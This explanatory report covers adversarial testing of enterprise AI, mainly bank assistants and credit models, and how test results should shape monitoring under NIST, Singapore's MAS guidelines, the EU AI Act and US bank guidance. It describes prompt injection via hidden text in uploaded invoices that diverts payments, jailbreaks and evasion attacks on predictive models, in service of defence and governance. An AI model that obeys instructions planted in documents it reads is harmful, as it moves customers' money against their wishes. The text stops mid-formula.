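# Adversarial attack testing in enterprise AI risk frameworks, and how its results can drive monitoring

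## Attack tests, risk frameworks and monitoring

An attack test is an attempt to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system misbehave by giving it hostile inputs. Companies test the systems they use, or pay outsiders to do so, to find weaknesses and measure how readily a system fails (its susceptibility). These tests are part of a wider activity called red teaming. A company that learns of a weakness can fix it, withhold the system, or deploy the system and monitor it more closely. Deciding how closely to monitor it is hard because a test and a live monitor measure different things.

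A bank might offer its customers an assistant based on a large language model. A customer types a question or uploads a document, such as an invoice. The application adds the bank's standing instructions (the system prompt), searches the bank's files for relevant passages and passes everything to the model. The model writes an answer or requests a tool, which might look up a balance, file a complaint or make a payment. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this loop repeats until the task is finished. Engineers call such a system an agent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same loop and treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software has to check before anything runs.

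### Evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It separates predictive systems, which classify or score, from generative systems, which produce text or images. The bank has both, since a predictive model checks the customer's face at login and a generative assistant then talks to the customer.

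An evasion attack is a small change to an input that makes a predictive model give the wrong output. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the change, while one who can only send inputs and see the outputs has to search for it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent search methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers often use simpler methods. In one study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

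A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid. For example, a customer might get a bank's assistant to draft a scam letter in the bank's style. Vassilev and colleagues group the manual techniques by the weakness they exploit. Some create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover. Attackers can also automate the search, using one model to write the attempts and a judge (a rule, classifier, model or person) to decide which succeeded.

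In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. The invoice, for example, might contain invisible text that directs the payment to another account. The victim is then the customer who uploads the file, and the attacker may never have opened the bank's website. The attack works because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so they can treat a stranger's sentence as an order from the bank. Vassilev and colleagues call this form "indirect" because they also count a user's own attempts to override the system prompt as injection. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it run code or send out private data, as well as give bad answers. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy on 9 November 2026, focused on attacks on agents, and will take comments until 18 December.

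### Testing the model and testing the application

Testers can attack the language model on its own. Suppliers often do this because they cannot know what each customer will build. Testers can also attack the whole application, including its system prompt, document search, tools, permissions and guardrails (the filters and rules that block or change inputs, outputs or actions). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit body for software security, recommends that companies deploying AI test the whole application. In OWASP's *AI security testing*, testers send attacks to the system's programming interface so that the production filters are tested too, and they use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system.

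The choice of where to measure an attack's success can change the result by a factor of ten. Suppose testers plant an instruction to divert a payment in 100 invoices. The bare model follows the instruction in 30 cases. In the application, a guardrail blocks 20 of those 30, and the payment service refuses seven of the remaining ten because the customer never confirmed them, so three payments go out. Testers could therefore report the assistant's susceptibility as 30%, 10% or 3%, depending on whether they measure at the model, after the guardrail or after the payment service.

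The bank's assistant can also be more vulnerable than a test of the bare model suggests. A model may refuse every forbidden request in a chat window, but that doesn't show whether an attacker could use an invoice to make it divert a payment. Once the bank connects documents and tools, attackers gain routes that the test could not have covered. A good score from the supplier is therefore weak evidence that the bank's assistant is secure, though a poor score is still a warning.

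OWASP also wants testers to attack each part of the system separately. They send forged tool requests directly to the access controls, bypassing the model, because a model under prompt injection can ignore a rule that exists only in the system prompt. They also log in as one customer and check whether the document search returns another customer's papers. If it does, the system fails the test even if the model does not repeat their contents, because the data has already crossed the boundary between customers. These checks show the bank which protections would still work if the model obeyed every hostile instruction, and Dehghantanha would have operators design their systems on the assumption that it will. OWASP's testers report anything they left untested as a separate finding.

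### The steps of an enterprise risk framework

A test result has no effect until it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. An enterprise risk framework is the set of routines a company uses to decide which systems it may run, under what conditions, and who is responsible for them. For AI, these routines commonly have seven steps. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the institute released on 26 January 2023 and is now revising, groups much the same work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes roles only in general terms, so the third column below follows common practice at large banks.

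| Step | What it means for the bank's assistant | Who does it | Nearest NIST function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The bank records the assistant, its supplier, its tools and the data within its reach | The business owner registers it; a central risk team keeps the list | Govern |
| Risk tier | The bank grades the use by the harm it could do | The business owner proposes a tier; the risk team confirms it | Map |
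| Validation | People who did not build the assistant check it, attack tests included | Independent validators and security testers | Measure |
| Approval | The bank decides whether to launch, and on what conditions | A senior executive or a committee | Manage |
| Monitoring | Staff log use, review alerts and repeat tests | Operations and security teams, who report to the risk team | Measure and manage |
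| Change control | Staff review each new model version, prompt or tool before release | Engineers propose; validators decide what needs a new test | Manage |
| Incident response | Staff contain a failure, inform those affected and repair the cause | The security team and the business owner, with legal staff | Manage |

The fit is loose because NIST did not design the functions as a sequence. Govern applies across all the others, and a company may take the functions in whatever order suits it. Monitoring falls under both measure, where staff observe how the system behaves in production, and manage, where they carry out a plan that also covers appeals, overrides, incident response and change management.

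The risk tier, also called materiality, applies to a particular use of a model, not to the model itself. An assistant that recites opening hours could be in the lowest tier, while the same model with access to payments would be near the top. The tier usually determines how much testing the bank does. For validation, NIST calls for assessors who were not the system's front-line developers, tests under conditions close to those of deployment, and a record of the test sets, metrics and tools. Validation includes attack tests alongside checks of accuracy, privacy and fairness. OWASP divides an attack test into eight stages: setting the scope, studying the system, identifying threats, writing attack scenarios, running them, assessing the risk, deciding on repairs, and retesting after the repairs.

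Approving a system takes judgement as well as numbers. Under OWASP's rule for prompt injection, a system fails if the bank cannot accept the severity of the harm given how likely the attack is, and testers must assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set. However, if an attack succeeds but also sets off an alert, testers may consider how fast staff would respond, and may pass the system on that basis. Because the bank's existing monitoring can change a test's result, it is important to test the alerts too.

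The executive who signs also cannot directly compare a 3% attack success rate with a credit loss or a flooded branch. In October 2026, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) invited comment on a revised guide to technology risk. The guide puts such risks into financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can weigh them against non-technical ones. Converting an attack test result in this way requires at least two figures from outside the test: the cost of a successful attack and the expected number of attempts.

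After launch, change control determines how long an attack test result stays valid, because a new tool or a supplier's new model version can invalidate it overnight. Incident response takes over when prevention fails. NIST asks for a working way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use, people who know that this is their job, and contingency plans in case a high-risk supplier's system fails. It also expects measurements to assist monitoring and response, but it sets no attack success rate at which a company must monitor a system more closely. Each company therefore has to choose its own trigger, a result or event fixed in advance that changes the level of monitoring.

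### What an attack success rate can and cannot show

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks tried, under a stated definition of success. Every part of that definition involves choices, and the invoices above gave three different rates from one set of attacks. The rate also shifts if the judge counts refusals as successes or misses real successes. Because a language model can answer the same input differently each time, OWASP has testers repeat their runs and report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

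Suppose the bank settles on the strictest finishing line and counts three diverted payments in 100 attempts. The observed rate is 3%. The underlying rate, which an endless series of similar attempts would reveal, could be a good deal lower or higher. Statisticians express that uncertainty with a confidence interval. The simplest textbook formula works badly for rare events, and here it would stretch from below zero to 6.3%. The Wilson interval avoids this. With an observed rate p, n attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

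centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in 100 attempts, the centre is 4.7% and the half-width is 3.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.0% to 8.5%. If a retest next quarter produced six successes in 100, the new interval would run from about 2.8% to 12.5% and overlap most of the old one, so a manager who reported that the risk had doubled might be describing chance variation. With 1,000 attempts and the same 3% success rate, the interval would narrow to roughly 2% to 4%.

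A test in which no attack succeeds needs the same caution. If the true success rate were p, the chance of no successes in 100 independent attempts would be (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts.

Attackers rarely stop at one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 3% and k = 50, this is about 78%. Because p is uncertain, the chance ranges from about 40% to about 99% across the Wilson interval for p.

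The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. That assumption would hold if random variation in the model's answers gave every invoice a 3% chance of success on each attempt. But suppose that three of the 100 invoices always work and the other 97 never do. The measured rate is still 3%. An attacker who picks one invoice at random and submits it 50 times has only a 3% chance of success, because resubmitting the same invoice never changes the result. An attacker who submits 50 different invoices from the set has a chance of about 88%, and one who has learned which invoices work needs only one attempt.

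Near-copies of a failed attack tend to fail together, which pulls the true figure below the formula's. Adaptive attacks raise it, because the attacker changes the method in response to the system's defences or earlier answers, and the fiftieth attempt can be far better than the first. The bank can also limit k, for instance by locking an account after five suspicious uploads. A figure such as 78% depends on one assumption about attackers, and anyone who quotes it should state that assumption.

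Dependence between attacks also makes the test less informative. Testers often make 100 attacks by rewording a handful of basic ones. If they write 20 variants of each of five templates, and the outcomes of variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction for clustered samples divides the sample size of 100 by 10.5. The test then provides about as much information as ten independent attempts, and zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of 26%.

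For some attacks, a rate is the wrong measure. In OWASP's procedure for evasion, testers search for as long as a realistic attacker could and would. One feasible input with unacceptable consequences can be enough to fail the system, however many harmless inputs they tried first.

### What happens in live use

Even a precise rate describes one system at one moment. Vassilev and colleagues note that an assessment can change when someone devises a new attack or the model becomes more capable, and that current tests may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proves that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. NIST takes the proof as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. Digital Watch's summary of the result, *New NIST study reveals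 inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, points out that companies can still harden their systems. The theorem doesn't show how soon a particular bank's guardrails will fail, or how many people are looking for a prompt that gets past them.

The number of attempted attacks matters as much as the success rate. If the 3% rate is exactly right and real attacks resemble those in the test, the bank can expect a diverted payment about once every three months with ten attempts a month, and 300 a month with 10,000 attempts. No attack test can measure how many attempts real attackers will make, because the testers make the attempts themselves.

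Evidence of how often a system is attacked has to come from live use. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. The figure is good evidence of how heavily the system was attacked, but weak evidence of how easily it could be fooled, because it leaves out impostors whom nobody noticed. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service in 2022, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

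Monitors have such gaps because detecting an adversarial input is, in general, as hard as classifying it correctly, according to a proof cited by Vassilev and colleagues. An attack that deceives the model may well deceive the monitor too. Attack tests measure how often attacks work when somebody tries them, while monitoring tracks how often people try and what follows, as far as the monitor can detect it.

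## Singapore's guidelines for financial firms and the EU AI Act

Singapore's financial regulator and the European Union (EU) both expect companies to test their AI and to monitor it, but neither has announced a rule requiring closer monitoring of a system that does badly in an attack test. A company could write such a rule for itself based on what they have published. Singapore's guidelines apply to every kind of AI at every financial firm. The EU's duties are legally binding, but most of them apply only to a list of high-risk uses.

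### From a review of banks to guidelines for every financial firm

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and also supervises its banks, insurers and investment firms. In mid-2024, MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. That December, it published the good practices it had found as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The review set no new requirements, but MAS advised other financial firms to draw on it. At the time, banks commonly used predictive models to detect fraud and money laundering. Most used generative AI only to help staff, so they would not yet have attempted an assistant that talks to customers and makes payments.

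On 13 November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines for all financial firms. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), a repost of the regulator's announcement, lists four subjects: oversight, risk management systems and procedures, controls over the AI life cycle, and the capabilities a firm needs. Attack tests belong with the life cycle controls, which run from data and testing through security and suppliers to monitoring and changes after launch. MAS also named specific threats, including prompt injection and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), according to Techgoondu (2025), a Singapore technology site.

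Project MindForge, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, worked with MAS on a risk management toolkit that gives more practical advice than MAS's draft guidelines. It came out on 20 March 2026, while MAS was considering comments on the draft. The toolkit covers predictive AI, generative AI and agents, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Its main handbook has four parts that match the draft guidelines, and it comes with case studies from the member firms.

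The Association of Banks in Singapore followed four days later with a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, based on more than 30 uses at its members. The law firm Rajah & Tann summarises both publications in *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. The handbook explains what to consider when choosing guardrails in two cases, one on extracting and summarising documents and the other on generating code. Rajah & Tann's summary mentions no attack tool or attack success rate for either case. A bank can use such advice to choose a filter for a document reader, but it would have to test the filter with attacks to learn how often it fails.

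MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all forms of AI, including agents, and firms may adopt them in two steps. According to Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capabilities apply from 7 October 2028.

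The order makes sense because a bank can't decide how thoroughly to test its systems until it knows which ones it has and what harm they could do. It also gives the bank two years before it must meet the new expectations on testing and monitoring. The bank could connect an agent to customers' accounts during that time, although MAS's existing rules on technology risk would still apply. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

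Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) are not law, so a firm commits no offence by departing from them, but MAS can consider the departure when it assesses how risky the firm is. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's four key expectations: firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage them across the life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk. None of these expectations ties the level of monitoring to the results of attack tests.

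The expectation on third-party AI will be hard to meet. Firms are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver even if somebody else developed or operates it, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). But in the 2024 review, MAS noted that banks may not know how thoroughly suppliers have tested their generative models. A supplier may also change a model without telling its customers if it considers the change immaterial. Some banks had responded by requiring advance notice of any change in their contracts. With that notice, a bank knows when to repeat its attack tests, but it doesn't get the supplier's results.

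### Thresholds, early warnings and kill switches

The banks in the 2024 review usually set their alert thresholds before launch. Developers picked performance measures for each use of a model, such as the share of fraud it misses, and agreed with the validators on the worst acceptable value. Once the model was live, staff tracked much the same measures against those thresholds. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* describes several other mechanisms, some much more common than others.

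| Mechanism | What it does | Banks that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Marks the worst performance the bank will accept | Most |
| Early-warning threshold | Alerts staff before performance reaches that limit | Some |
| Separate thresholds for retraining and redevelopment | Distinguish a model that needs newer data from one that needs rebuilding | Some |
| Escalation | Directs each incident to the right level of the bank, according to its materiality | Most |
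| Fallback plan | Moves the work to another system or to people | All, particularly for high-risk or critical functions |
| Kill switch | Turns off a model that has exceeded the bank's tolerance for risk | A few, for mission-critical uses such as trading |

Staff record a breach as an incident and follow it until they have resolved it, which can mean retraining, rebuilding or retiring the model. A rebuilt model goes back through validation and approval. A kill switch is only useful if the bank has something to replace the model with, so MAS pairs it with a contingency plan that staff can put into effect quickly.

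For example, suppose a bank uses a model to read payment details from invoices, and validators find that it is 98% accurate. The bank sets an early warning at 96%, and staff check 500 invoices by hand each month. They expect ten errors, and the warning goes off if they find more than 20, which would almost never happen if the model were still 98% accurate. But if its true accuracy slipped to 96%, the warning would go off in only about 44% of months. A stricter threshold of 97%, which 16 errors would trigger, would raise that to about 85%. It would also cause a false alarm in about one month in 20 while the model is working normally.

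Some banks accepted this drawback for models that update themselves, which they call "dynamic AI". Fraud detection is the usual case, because scammers keep changing their behaviour to avoid being caught. The bank has to justify letting such a model update automatically and define what may change. It might, for example, allow retraining on recent data but forbid changes to the model's design. It also checks the incoming data more thoroughly and sets stricter alert thresholds.

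This practice is the closest thing in the review to a rule that models more susceptible to attack should be monitored more closely. The bank watches the model more closely because it knows before launch that the model will change. MAS does not extend the practice to models that do badly in attack tests, but a bank could do so itself, on the grounds that validation is a less reliable guide to live behaviour in both cases.

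If it did, stricter versions of the same alerts might not help. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 invoices a month, attackers have tampered with ten of them, and all ten attacks work. The model's accuracy falls from 98% to 97.9%, far too little to set off any alert. The 500 invoices that staff check by hand have only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten. Gradual deterioration shows up in an average because it affects many cases, but an attacker may need only a few. To catch this attack, the bank would have to monitor something that the attack changes, such as payments to an account that the supplier has never used.

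### Attack tests in the 2024 review

MAS briefly discusses attack tests as one kind of stress test. Some of the banks checked how their models behaved under unexpected inputs or conditions, and MAS gives "adversarial testing or red teaming types of exercises" as examples. It considers these tests especially important for high-risk and customer-facing uses. The banks learned from them the conditions under which a model would stop working as expected or could create security or ethical problems. The review contains no attack success rates and does not name the tools the banks used.

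The more advanced banks assessed generative AI systems at three levels: the model alone, often through public benchmarks and leaderboards, then its performance on the bank's own tasks, and finally the whole system. Banks also tested generative models for security vulnerabilities. Most had filters on inputs and outputs, and an output filter could send a suspicious answer to a person for review. MAS warned that systems with free-text inputs are difficult to test comprehensively because it is hard to foresee every scenario.

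The review comes closest to linking testing with monitoring when it describes what happens after validators find a problem. Before launch, developers propose a remedy, and the validators have to agree to it. The remedy can be a change to the model or a compensating control, meaning a safeguard elsewhere that makes up for the weakness. Closer monitoring than the system would get by default could be such a control. MAS does not mention it as a response to a failed attack test, so the link is an inference from practices that the review describes separately.

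Banks have already made similar decisions about generative AI pilots. They limited how long a pilot could run and how many people could use it, and some also monitored its usage and outputs closely for anomalies. Those banks increased monitoring because they were uncertain about the system, even though they had not measured a weakness in it.

Banks would also have to track an attack success rate differently from the measures they already track. Staff can estimate a model's accuracy by checking a sample of its live work, but they can't calculate its attack success rate this way because they don't know how many of the inputs were attacks. The bank has to repeat the test to find out whether the rate has changed. The banks in the review already revalidated their models periodically, and revalidated the most critical ones more often and more intensively. A bank could add attack tests to that schedule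 and test a susceptible system more often.

### The industry's objections and MAS's answer

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 members, supported the draft's aims but wanted it narrower. In its response of 30 January 2026, ASIFMA (2026) complained that firms might have to apply full governance to minor internal tools, and that the draft did not consistently scale life cycle controls to risk. It proposed lighter monitoring for uses that are not material.

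MAS and the industry therefore agree that some systems need closer monitoring than others, but they disagreed about how to identify those systems. In the 2024 review, banks judged materiality by a system's impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. ASIFMA objected to using complexity as a main factor, calling it an unreliable measure that would soon be out of date. In its view, risk depends on how a firm uses a model and what happens if the model fails.

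The objection is partly right, since even a simple model can do great damage if it approves payments. But complexity still matters to security, because added tools and document sources give attackers more ways in. An attack test measures that exposure more directly than a count of the system's parts. To address ASIFMA's objection, a bank could therefore keep assessing impact and reliance, but replace some of its judgement about complexity with measurements of how susceptible the system is to attack. Neither ASIFMA nor MAS has proposed this.

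ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm buys, and to leave out AI that its suppliers use in their own operations or to deliver a service. The number of suppliers with some AI in their products is large and growing, and the trade body doubted that a firm could meaningfully apply every expectation to all of them. It also worried that a full inventory of AI uses could be so burdensome that firms would adopt less AI, and it found it unclear whether several agents running on one underlying system would each need an entry.

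Whether agents are listed separately also matters for testing. Two agents may share a model but have different tools and permissions, so an attack that fails against one may succeed against the other. A single entry for both would be easier to maintain, but a test result attached to it could mislead the people who decide how to monitor each agent.

The association also argued that most firms already had committees able to oversee AI and shouldn't have to create another. It wanted firms to be able to rely on their parent companies' global or regional structures. It also thought the draft still rested on assumptions from traditional machine learning, even though MAS had acknowledged agents.

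MAS made some concessions, mostly on timing. Firms now have 24 months to prepare for the life cycle controls, instead of the 12 originally planned. MAS also lets each firm decide how best to meet the expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use, and reported "strong support" among respondents for a proportionate, principles-based approach, as Tan notes. The final guidelines still cover all financial firms and all forms of AI, and firms remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

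A bank that buys a service containing AI may therefore be responsible for a system that it has no permission to attack. It can ask the supplier for test results, negotiate the right to run its own tests, or place its own controls around what the service is allowed to do. If the supplier refuses the first two, the bank can rely only on its own controls and monitoring. It would then monitor the system more closely to make up for not knowing how susceptible it is to attack, rather than because of a bad test result.

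### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, bases most of its duties on how a company uses an AI system. A system is high-risk if a bank uses it to decide whether a person is creditworthy, or if an insurer uses it to price a person's life or health cover. The high-risk list leaves out fraud detection and face checks that only confirm a customer's identity. A bank's customer assistant isn't on the list either, unless the bank lets it assess creditworthiness.

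As a result, the system most exposed to prompt injection can fall outside the Act's detailed duties on testing and monitoring. In Singapore, the same guidelines cover both this assistant and a credit model. Separate EU legislation on the resilience of financial firms' technology requires banks to secure the assistant, but it does not set rules specific to AI models. The Act is stronger for the systems within its scope. Companies that breach their duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

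The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and the EU postponed the duties through amendments in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A European bank must therefore meet binding duties on its credit model about ten months before a Singaporean bank reaches the deadline for MAS's life cycle controls.

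Most of the duties in the EU AI Act fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so it has to decide what counts as a pass before running the tests.

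For example, a bank might decide in advance that it wants 95% confidence that at most 2% of evasion attempts against its credit model would succeed. To pass, the model would have to resist about 150 independent attempts in a row. The EU AI Act sets no such figure. The provider chooses the metric and the threshold, so a lenient threshold could make a weak system look compliant.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and the exploitation of flaws in the model. The article does not name prompt injection, but its general duty to resist outside manipulation is broad enough to include it.

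Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act together imply a requirement for attack testing, although Article 15 does not state one explicitly. Under Article 9, tests must show that the system meets all the high-risk requirements, including those on cybersecurity in Article 15. A provider would struggle to show that a credit model resists evasion without testing evasion attacks on it.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release according to a written plan. Throughout the system's lifetime, the provider collects and analyses performance data, some of it from deployers, to check that the system still complies. Article 9 explicitly requires the provider to use this data when assessing risk, to look for risks it had missed.

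The Act contains no equivalent instruction to adjust monitoring in response to a test, but Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the system's risks. If an attack test shows that a credit model is easier to fool than the provider thought, a regulator could reasonably expect a more demanding monitoring plan. This is an inference from the proportionality requirement. No article specifies how susceptible a model must be to need extra monitoring, or what that monitoring should include.

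A bank that buys a credit model from a supplier is only a deployer under the EU AI Act, and test results can reach it through the supplier's instructions for use. Article 13 requires the supplier to provide these instructions and to state in them the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested, along with any known circumstances that could affect those levels. Article 26 then requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions.

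Suppose the supplier finds that applicants can often turn a rejection into an approval by slightly changing how they describe their job. It could report the weakness in the instructions and advise lenders to review repeated applications from the same person. The lender's monitoring would then depend directly on the result of an attack test. But the supplier would have to describe the weakness in enough detail for the lender to act, and the supplier has a commercial reason to be vague.

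The route is weaker still for banks because of an exception in Article 26, under which a financial firm meets the duty to monitor by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. This spares banks from running two parallel systems, but the level of monitoring may then depend on general governance rules that were not written with attacks on AI in mind.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which helps if somebody discovers an attack long after it happened. If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. A bad result from the bank's own attack test could give it such a reason, and the bank would then have to suspend use rather than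 just monitor the system more closely.

The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind a bank might build its assistant on. Under Article 55, their developers have had to run these tests since August 2025 to find and reduce large-scale risks, and to document them for the EU's AI Office. Developers must also give technical information to companies that build on their models, but they do not have to include the test results. A bank that wants the results has to negotiate for them or rely on what its supplier publishes.

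## Fraud and credit models at US banks

The main US guidance on banks' models covers the predictive systems that score loans and flag fraud, but not generative AI or agents, which Singapore's guidelines include. It does not call for attack tests even on the predictive systems, but researchers have recently run such tests using public loan and card data. Their results depend heavily on what they let the attacker change.

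### The guidance of April 2026

From 2011, US banks managed their models under guidance called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it after the 2008 financial crisis with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. SR 11-7 set no size threshold for banks, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models.

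Under SR 26-2, banks should match their effort to the risk. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on its output. Complexity counts separately, as part of the model's inherent risk, which is close to what ASIFMA wanted in Singapore. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it and watch for signs that it is becoming material.

The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. The agencies also withdrew older documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew several, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

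The guidance gives several examples of testing, such as running a model on data from a later period than the one its developers used. Such tests show how well a model performs with new customers or in a changed economy, but not how well it performs when an applicant is trying to fool it. The guidance also excludes fixed rules from its definition of a model. A fraud system might combine a learned score with a rule that holds any first payment above $5,000, and only the score would count as a model. A fraudster has to get past both, so it makes sense for testers to attack them together.

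The guidance comes closest to heightened monitoring when it discusses models that a bank needs urgently. If the bank starts using such a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. It also suggests that monitoring plans cover a model's known limitations. By inference, a bank could record a weak attack test result as one of those limitations.

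### Generative AI outside the guidance

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their ordinary risk management to choose controls for it. They also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December.

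The American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion. Its president, Rob Nichols, said the old guidance had created uncertainty and made it harder for banks to innovate, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026).

Most banks had already avoided validating Microsoft's Copilot assistant under the old guidance by classing it as a productivity tool, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an opinion article from the trade publication Risk.net. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated such assistants by default.

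Opponents of validation argue that it delays useful tools and is a poor fit for them. Under SR 11-7, validators assessed a model's theoretical basis and compared its past predictions with actual outcomes, which is hard to do with a system that gives different answers to the same question. "You cannot validate a foundation model," the head of AI at one large bank told Risk.net. Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, agrees that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense. He still wants banks to classify generative systems and the applications built on them as models, so that validators find their weaknesses and banks have to manage them. He bases this recommendation on tests whose results he has kept confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

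The objection about foundation models is weak when applied to attack tests, because a bank can attack the whole application and count the failures without explaining how the model inside it works.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warned that examiners would still ask banks how they test and monitor generative AI. On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these questions, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the US government's new term for AI. The framework mainly covers generative AI and agents, and its 16 components include testing and performance monitoring. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow.

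The OCC's framework sets no requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm writes that banks may base monitoring thresholds on a system's potential consequences, its autonomy, how much its behaviour varies and how fast it changes. Susceptibility to attack is not on that list, but the framework does suggest monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and a successful attack is often such an event.

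### An evasion test, step by step

To test whether applicants can fool a bank's credit model, testers first decide which fields an applicant can change. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, attacked models trained on loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. They let the attacker alter six fields: annual income, the ratio of debt to income, two measures of revolving debt such as card balances, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. Choosing these fields takes judgement. For example, lenders usually get card balances from a credit bureau, so an applicant can't type in a lower figure but might be able to move the debt elsewhere for a month.

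Testers then limit the size of each change, but the same stated limit can allow very different changes depending on the units. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled the numerical fields to run from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.1. If incomes in the data ran from zero to $250,000, an applicant could overstate their income by up to $25,000. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, also sets a limit of 0.1, but measures it in standard deviations. For the incomes in Niewzwaag and colleagues' data, that would be about $6,000.

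Niewzwaag and colleagues chose their limit partly because it did noticeable damage without making the model collapse. A bank would do better to base its limit on what applicants could plausibly claim without triggering a check, and then report the resulting damage. *CaFA* (2025) describes a system that accounts for the attacker's effort when searching for changes.

The altered record must also make sense as a whole. For a loan of L dollars at a monthly interest rate r over t months, the monthly instalment is:

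instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

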